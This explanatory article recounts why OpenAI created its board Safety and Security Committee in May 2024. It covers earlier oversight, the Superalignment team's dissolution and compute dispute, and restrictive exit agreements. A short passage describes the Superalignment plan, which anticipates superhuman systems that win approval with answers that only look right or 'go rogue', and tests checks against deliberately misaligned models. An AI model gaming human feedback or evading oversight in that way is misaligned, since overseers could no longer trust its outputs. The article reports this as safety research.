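# Why OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024

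## What was the Safety and Security Committee, and what oversight did OpenAI have before it?

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The board formed it on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across the company's projects and operations. In the previous two weeks, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI, and the company had dissolved the Superalignment team they led, which studied how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people would do what people intend. Reporters had also exposed the restrictive agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, and two former directors had written in *The Economist* that the company could not govern itself. OpenAI mentioned none of this when it announced the committee, but wrote that it had "recently begun training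 its next frontier model", meaning a model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

OpenAI (2024) named nine members to the committee, four of them directors. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired both the board and the committee. The other three directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some early coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024), listed Altman first among the leaders, although Taylor was the chair.

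The other five were senior staff:

- Aleksander Madry, head of Preparedness, the team that tests whether new models could contribute to catastrophes
- Lilian Weng, head of Safety Systems
- John Schulman, head of Alignment Science (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend)
- Matt Knight, head of Security
- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, who had only just taken over that post from Sutskever

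OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, and John Carlin, a former Department of Justice official, according to Reuters' *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined OpenAI's board and the committee in June.

The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, though its four members made up a majority of the board's seven directors at the time. Its first job was to "evaluate and further develop" OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days, ending in late August. The board would then review the recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted, as far as safety and security allowed. That update, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), came out on 16 September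 and announced a new chair and a more independent status for the committee.

### The nonprofit board and November 2023

Advice to OpenAI's board carried unusual weight because a nonprofit controlled the for-profit company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times their investment for first-round investors, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

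The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. The Charter is the company's statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally at least as capable as humans. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but the nonprofit still controls the business, and the committee still belongs to the nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

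A handful of directors had the formal power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive without asking its investors. On 17 November 2023, they removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, from the board. The board said publicly that Altman had not been candid with it. According to Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, employees and Microsoft pressed the directors to reverse their decision, and most of the old board resigned. On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman.

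The resulting board had three members, listed in Reuters' *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?* (2024) as Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. The day after the deal, Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that talks were continuing about three former directors: Sutskever, who had helped lead the dismissal and then recanted; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. None of them kept a seat. Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist*, and in 2026 they testified about the dismissal in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, as Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

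Altman had asked for a board seat during the November talks, but the directors refused. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that he would rejoin the board alongside three new directors: Seligman; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven members, of whom only D'Angelo had been part of the group that dismissed Altman. This board created the Safety and Security Committee eleven weeks later.

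### The checks that already existed

OpenAI had two formal procedures for deciding whether a model was safe to release. The older one was review by the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. The board had to review any model that crossed an agreed capability threshold before its first release, or before either company put it into a product. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and included results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. Microsoft wrote that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this review.

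According to later reporting, the procedure failed at least once. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

The second procedure was OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal. It covers catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. The Preparedness team tests each model in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. In each area it grades the risk as low, medium, high or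 critical, both with and without safeguards. For CBRN threats, a model reaches "medium" if it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. It reaches "high" if it gives such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or if it lets an expert develop a new threat.

OpenAI may release a model only if its grade with safeguards is medium or lower, and may continue developing it only if that grade is high or lower. The team is supposed to repeat its tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has more than doubled. OpenAI conceded that its first definitions of the levels were "speculative".

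OpenAI's Preparedness team sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints in consultation with the board. The group's chair forwards each case to the leadership with a draft of what to do next, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. The leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, since OpenAI specified that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board receives the paperwork automatically and, where necessary, "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Press coverage at the time focused on this last power, as in KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*.

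The chief executive decided first, and the board could reverse a decision if the directors later noticed a mistake. When OpenAI published the framework, the board had three members, and the framework assigned this oversight to the whole board rather than to a particular director or committee.

The arrangement was still new when OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model it announced in mid-May 2024. An OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal knew that time for testing would be tight. In April the representative agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already examined, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities so that it could start as soon as it had the model. By the company's own account,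 people were following the procedure, but testing had to fit around a launch date.

### What the committee added

The new committee gave a named group of directors specific responsibility for safety and security. Their remit covered all of OpenAI's projects and operations, while the framework covered only catastrophic risk. They also had to examine the company's safety procedures by a fixed date, and OpenAI committed to publishing something afterward. The full board could already overrule a release, but nothing in the announcement gave the committee that power.

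OpenAI later described the roles of the committee and the older Safety Advisory Group. According to its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the group evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the leadership, while the committee oversees major model releases. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI had not spelled out this sequence in May 2024.

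The committee's membership fitted awkwardly with its role as a check. Madry ran the team whose reports the framework relied on, and Knight ran the team responsible for its security controls. Altman had the oddest position. As chief executive, he made release decisions by default, but he also sat on the committee that advised the board about those decisions and had a vote on the board, which could reverse them. Including the five staff members made practical sense because a 90-day review of technical safeguards needs people who know how the safeguards work. The case for including Altman is weaker because his own decisions were among the things to be overseen.

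### What else was under way in May 2024

The departures and disclosures of the previous two weeks could have prompted the committee, but OpenAI itself pointed to its next model. It expected the resulting systems to reach "the next level of capabilities on our path to AGI" and said it welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". The week before, according to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had likened GPT-4 to an orca and its successor to a whale. The start of a large training run is a sensible time to review safeguards, particularly under a framework that calls for tests during training. However, OpenAI did not say when the run started, so the run explains why a review came in the spring or summer of 2024 better than why OpenAI announced it on 28 May.

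There is firmer evidence that some change was coming. On 21 May, a week before the announcement, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The update lists ten safety practices. The last is the existing decision process, in which the advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership decides and the board oversees. The list does not include a board committee for safety. OpenAI wrote that its practices would have to evolve for the next frontier model. It wanted security that could eventually withstand attacks by sophisticated state actors, and more time for safety testing before major launches, and it promised to say more "in the coming weeks". The committee may well have been part of what it had in mind. But Sutskever and Leike had left the week before, so the update cannot show that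 OpenAI was planning a committee before they resigned.

At the same summit, OpenAI and 15 other companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and in extreme cases not develop or release a model at all. The sixth commitment, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is the most relevant to a board committee. In it, the companies promise to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

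A board committee on safety would count towards that promise but was not required. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks. OpenAI was under less pressure than most because it already had one, the Preparedness Framework. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, cited that framework in her statement for the summit as an example of the practices that the commitments would spread.

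The board had also promised governance changes in March 2024, when it announced that the law firm WilmerHale had finished investigating Altman's dismissal. OpenAI listed new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and "additional Board committees", of which it named only one, for mission and strategy. The announcement did not mention a safety committee or say when the other committees would be created. A safety committee would still have been a natural next step under that plan, and by late May the directors had been in place long enough to create one.

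### Dates, 13 to 30 May 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI announces GPT-4o. |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announce that they are leaving OpenAI. |
| 17 May | Leike publicly criticises OpenAI's safety priorities on X. |
| 17 May | News outlets report that OpenAI has dissolved the Superalignment team. |
| 17 May | *Vox* reports on OpenAI's exit agreements. |
| 18 May | Sam Altman responds on X to the report about the exit agreements. |
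| 21 May | OpenAI and 15 other companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. |
| 21 May | OpenAI publishes its safety update for the Seoul summit. |
| 22 May | *Vox* publishes a second report on the exit agreements, with company documents. |
| 23 May | OpenAI tells former employees that it is releasing them from nondisparagement terms. |
| 26 May | *The Economist* publishes the article by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. |
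| 28 May | OpenAI's board forms the Safety and Security Committee. |
| 28 May | Leike joins Anthropic. |
| 30 May | *The Economist* publishes a reply by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. |

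## Why did Sutskever and Leike leave, and what happened to their team?

Leike said he left because OpenAI's leaders were putting products ahead of safety. Sutskever said he was leaving for a new project and spoke warmly of the company, without citing Leike's concern. Within days of their announcements, OpenAI dissolved the team they had led.

### What the Superalignment team was for

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making chatbots behave well. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. That works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A person can judge a short email but might miss the flaw in a long piece of research by a system much smarter than they are. Training on mistaken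 ratings would then reward answers that only look right. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) concedes that the company had no solution for steering such a system or "preventing it from going rogue".

The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of compute to have it work out how to align more powerful systems. To make sure it could first trust this automated researcher, the team intended to use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model, and to test whether its checks caught models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

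OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that the team should know which techniques to use after two years and have the automated researcher mostly finished after three. If the team missed its goal, he said, it would have to tell the public. He also wanted to avoid a situation in which a company is fairly sure that a new system is safe and stands to earn a billion dollars a week from it, but its safety experts keep asking for another week.

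### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That amount was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. It is less clear whether the effort would get that amount each year or in total over the four years.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total compute then doubled every year.

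| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

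A casual reader might assume the most generous reading, 20% of all compute as it grows. Salib (2024), for instance, described the promise in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. The words "secured to date" rule out that reading but allow the other three, so the team could have expected anywhere from 1 to 20 units in the first year.

People inside OpenAI were uncertain about this too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said that the team never learned which version applied, and that OpenAI never set a clear way of calculating the 20%. The promised compute was also for aligning superintelligence, a problem to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted some of those teams' compute toward the 20%.

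Kahn reported in *Fortune* on 21 May 2024 that the Superalignment team never received the compute it had been promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less than 20% through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget. The team could request more computing time between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The same people said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

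The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were close to a team that had just lost its leaders and may well have taken its side, but they agreed on the central point, and Leike had already complained publicly about compute.

Their account does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the company still had until mid-2027 to provide it. But OpenAI did not make this argument, which makes it less convincing. OpenAI also refused the team's requests for more compute when the team was still far below the promised amount, which makes it hard to believe that the company meant to be generous later.

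### 14 to 17 May 2024

On Tuesday 14 May, the day after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost a decade. In his farewell post, he wrote that he was confident the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). SecurityWeek's *A Former OpenAI Leader Says Safety Has ‘Taken a Backseat’* reports that he said he would work on a project that was meaningful to him but gave no details. In June he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligent system.

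Sutskever's resignation mostly made official a six-month absence. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, never returned to work after Altman came back, and that he neither directed the Superalignment team's research nor had access to it. This contradicted reports that he was still leading the team remotely. On their account, he had an obvious reason to leave that had little to do with any decision OpenAI made in May. Some coverage nevertheless attributed Leike's reasons to him. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* states that both men left after complaining about safety.

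Leike also announced on 14 May that he was leaving, and his last day was Thursday 16 May. Some reports date his resignation to Friday 17 May because he explained it that day in a series of posts on X.

Bloomberg reported on the same Friday that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. The company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research.

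### What Leike said

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. So his resignation did not follow from one event, such as the launch of GPT-4o. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact as well as alignment, his own team's subject. Other teams were responsible for several of these areas, so he was asking for more than a bigger budget for Superalignment.

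Leike's complaint about compute was more limited than some coverage suggested. He wrote that his team had "sometimes" struggled for compute in recent months and that its research was getting harder to do. The claim that OpenAI had broken its 20% promise came from Kahn's sources, not from Leike. Five of them said the problem got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, when the team lost Sutskever, the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, Sutskever's loss of influence cannot be the whole explanation. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious projects.

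The best-known line in the thread is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike dated this to "the past years", which include the time he helped run OpenAI's alignment work. This is the hardest of his claims to check from outside, and he does not name a particular product or a skipped safety step in the thread. The tight testing schedule for GPT-4o is consistent with the claim, although OpenAI did carry out those tests. Leike was well placed to judge the culture, but he was also a manager who had lost an argument over resources.

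Leike ended by asking OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company" and told its employees he was counting on them to change the culture. A board committee could recommend such a change but had no power to give researchers more compute.

### How Altman and Brockman replied

Altman's first response was conciliatory. He thanked Leike for his contributions and "didn't take the bait", as Palazzolo puts it in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. On 18 May, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer statement, which Neowin reproduces in full.

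They argued that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted the Preparedness Framework to make its safety work more systematic. They expected future models to act on users' behalf, which would require "an enormous amount of foundational work". They wrote that they did not know when OpenAI would meet its safety bar for releasing such systems, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

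The statement does not mention compute, the 20% promise or the end of the Superalignment team. It also does not mention a new committee, although the board created one ten days later. Altman and Brockman came closest to answering Leike when they wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing models under development rather than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

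That contrast is a little unfair to the Superalignment team. Leike had told Filan that alignment was a practical problem, that researchers should try ideas and measure the results, and that his team's methods ought to help with GPT-5. He and Altman both wanted experiments, but they seem to have disagreed about how much OpenAI should spend on problems its models did not yet have.

### Who else left in 2024

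At least six other safety researchers from several teams had left OpenAI in the months before Kahn's article. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April and said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on governance, resigned too. Salib cites his resignation as further evidence that OpenAI had changed, but does not quote him giving a reason for it.

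OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who had contributed to the Superalignment announcement, later said the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comments. Their dismissals are not evidence that they, like Kokotajlo, had lost faith in the company.

Leike joined Anthropic, a rival founded by earlier leavers from OpenAI, on 28 May, the day the board created its committee. A week earlier, Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) had suggested that the May resignations might be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of moving fast. Fortune (2024) listed eight more people who had left by late August, including Schulman, who also went to Anthropic. Three of the five staff members on the new committee left their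 safety posts within six months: OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry in July, Schulman left in August, and Lilian Weng left in November, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a second team focused on the longer term, and moved its staff to other departments. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned at the same time. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish.

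Rosie Campbell, who had worked on that team, testified about the change in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his suit against Altman and OpenAI. She told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. After Altman's return, she had also worried that the new directors had less experience of safety than the people they replaced. She left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted. (The same article dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but the reports from May of that year show that it had already happened.)

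In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of compute, like that provided through the company's deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is in tension with Leike's complaint, because his safety research also needed a lot of compute, and OpenAI's commercial deals helped to pay for it. Campbell's sworn account of a shift towards products supports Leike's, though it is one employee's view and she was a witness for Musk's side. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish whether her description was right.

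### Did OpenAI abandon safety work?

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued on 22 May 2024 that the departures showed OpenAI had stopped supporting safety work. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI to work, with the strongest models to study and plenty of money. People who took the danger seriously would leave only if the company's support for safety work had clearly ended. He thought it implausible that the team had become unnecessary, since Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to other prestigious jobs at OpenAI. If the company's leaders had become less worried, he thought it irresponsible to disband the team after only ten months.

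Salib's argument fits Leike better than Sutskever, whose break with Altman is enough to explain his departure. But Leike's move to Anthropic weakens Salib's premise that researchers who left were giving up their best chance to work on the problem. Leike could continue that work elsewhere, so to decide to leave, he only had to think that OpenAI had become a worse place to do it.

Superalignment was only part of OpenAI's safety work. TIME (2024) described it as the most ambitious of the company's three safety teams. The Preparedness and Safety Systems teams still existed in late May, and their heads joined the board's committee. In 2023 Leike had told Filan that probably more than a hundred people elsewhere in OpenAI were working on aligning its existing models. OpenAI offered the 25 or so remaining Superalignment staff other work inside the company, which suggests it did not want to get rid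 of them.

Some outsiders saw advantages in the change. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping Superalignment apart from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, because it could set the two groups against each other. In the same article, The Information warned that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power.

But the other teams were mostly working on different problems. Preparedness measured whether a model was dangerous, and the people improving ChatGPT relied on human feedback, the method that Leike expected to fail for much smarter systems. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, research on that problem lost its dedicated leaders and its clearest claim to a share of the company's compute. OpenAI had given the work a lower priority than it promised in July 2023, though it did not abandon it entirely.

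## How did OpenAI's exit agreements restrain former employees?

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. They also had to keep the promise secret. The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when *Vox* published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), three days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Within a week, OpenAI dropped the threat and said it was releasing most former employees from the promise.

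### How the agreements worked

OpenAI's employees earned much of their pay as profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's profits. The units vest over time, and most employees assumed that OpenAI could not take back vested units, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could not sell their units on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, when the company let them sell to investors.

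The restrictions worked as follows:

1. When they joined, employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they did not, OpenAI could cancel their units, including vested ones.
2. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. Someone who read the joining papers carefully could reasonably have expected nothing more.
3. When they left, OpenAI sent them a much longer contract. It included a nondisparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and a confidentiality clause, which forbade them even to acknowledge the agreement.
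4. If they hesitated, OpenAI reminded them that their equity was at risk.

Employees therefore accepted the condition long before they saw what it involved, and then had little time to consider it. A second *Vox* article, published on 22 May and excerpted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, describes two cases in which OpenAI's exit documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that refusing to sign could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". According to *Business Insider*, California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told *Vox* that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

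One former employee refused the first contract and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would have kept his units, but they would have been worth little to him if he could never sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo also refused to sign when he left, risking all his OpenAI equity to keep the right to criticise the company. He estimated that this equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Even so, he was not completely free to speak, because he still had to honour the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

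### What Altman said he knew

After the first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on X on 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote that the provision should never have been there, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

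Neither *Vox* article identifies anyone whose vested equity OpenAI cancelled, so Altman's first claim may well be true. Kokotajlo believed he had given his up, but OpenAI later said it had not cancelled any. This is still a weak defence of the agreements, because OpenAI had no need to cancel equity while people believed the threat and signed.

His claim that he didn't know is harder to accept, because for her second article Piper obtained hundreds of pages of documents, some of which senior executives had signed.

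| Document | Signed by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Told leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units |
| Exit contract | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Imposed lifelong nondisparagement and secrecy |
| Incorporation documents for the company that held employees' equity, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | Let OpenAI cancel vested units and choose who could sell them |

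Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the terms. They were unusual for the industry and appeared in several passages of the documents he signed. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause, since chief executives sign a lot of legal paperwork. But when *Vox* asked OpenAI how the terms could have got into the documents without his knowledge, the company did not directly answer.

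Other executives knew before the first article. In a message to staff leaked to *Vox*, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Yet OpenAI was still sending exit papers with similar terms at the end of April, and it did not tell former employees that their equity was safe until after the press reports.

### What OpenAI released people from

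On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also said it would remove nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from existing terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

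The release seems to have reached most of the people it was meant for. Piper later wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the announcement, and many others, told her OpenAI had released them. Some people who had left before 2019 did not get the message but could get a release by asking. She knew of no one OpenAI had refused to release, apart from people with mutual agreements.

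Sceptics pointed out that few former employees in influential policy jobs had said publicly that they were free to speak. That is weak evidence that OpenAI had not released them, since many people would rather not discuss an old employer's contracts. But the secrecy clause also made it hard to check whom OpenAI had released. One former employee realised that although she could now criticise the company, she might still be forbidden to mention that she had ever promised not to. She asked OpenAI for permission to mention it, and the company agreed.

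The message did not settle who could take part in tender offers. OpenAI told *Vox* that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This statement was less firm than OpenAI's promise about cancellation, and it did not rule out excluding people for reasons other than where they worked.

### Would the clauses have held up in court?

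OpenAI withdrew its standard clauses before a court could rule on them. A lawyer who commented on the reports in May 2024, without having seen the contracts, thought the clauses were probably unenforceable under general contract law.

A contract normally requires each side to give something new in exchange for what it gets. In exchange for a promise of silence, OpenAI offered to let departing employees keep units they had already earned. If the units already belonged to them, OpenAI gave nothing new. The two sides must also agree to the same thing, and an employee who agreed to a "general release" had probably not agreed to lifelong silence. On this argument, a departing employee could have had a lawyer draft an ordinary release of legal claims and signed that instead.

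In reply, OpenAI could have argued that employees had accepted its power over their units from the start, and the joining papers might have defined "general release" more broadly than usual. The company could also have offered something in return, such as its own promise not to criticise the employee. The exception for mutual agreements was therefore significant, because it kept in place the restrictions OpenAI had the best chance of enforcing.

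Federal labour law and California law offered some protection as well. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' right to organise, ruled against separation agreements that broadly forbade criticism. California protected people who disclosed unlawful conduct at work. But neither rule clearly covered a researcher who thought OpenAI was acting legally but taking too many risks with AI.

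An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet because they have to risk a lawsuit to find out that it is unenforceable. For the family with $1.7 million in equity, even a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $85,000, before legal fees. The family would bear the whole cost of speaking, while the benefit would go mostly to the public. OpenAI could also leave someone out of a tender offer and wait for them to sue, rather than suing them itself. Because employees could not discuss the agreements, they could not easily compare advice or share the cost of a challenge.

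### How the agreements distorted the public record

The agreements allowed former employees to praise OpenAI but not to criticise it, so the public comments of those who signed may have been more favourable than their private views. The agreements also made silence hard to interpret. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, answered "no comment" when asked why he left OpenAI in February 2024. He might have had a complaint he could not make, or he might not have wanted to discuss it.

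Sutskever's warm farewell is, for the same reason, weak evidence about whether he shared Leike's concerns. He may have meant every word, but if he had already signed a nondisparagement agreement, he could not have published a hostile post. Piper later wrote that Sutskever's agreement was mutual, in which case the release on 23 May did not apply to him.

The agreements did not prevent all former employees from criticising OpenAI. Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned, but he published his criticisms six days before OpenAI began releasing former employees from their nondisparagement obligations. Cullen O'Keefe, who had also left, said he had no such obligations.

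Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned on 14 May, spoke out later that month. She shared the concerns about safety and added others about decision-making, accountability and transparency, which shows that the worries extended beyond the Superalignment team. In mid-May, outsiders would have known about Leike's complaints but not hers, and could not have known how many others were holding back.

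### From the right to warn to SB 53

On 4 June 2024, a week after OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that some of them told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first and had used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet.

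The signatories wanted AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk and using vested benefits to punish it. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI had announced a whistleblower hotline in March, but a company hotline does not let employees take concerns to an outside body. Their most demanding request was that companies not punish people for revealing confidential information about risks if other channels had failed. A company could object that this would let employees decide for themselves when its secrets no longer deserved protection. The signatories accepted that trade secrets needed protection. But they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

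In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A threat can therefore break the rule even if the company never carries it out, which matters for Altman's defence. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

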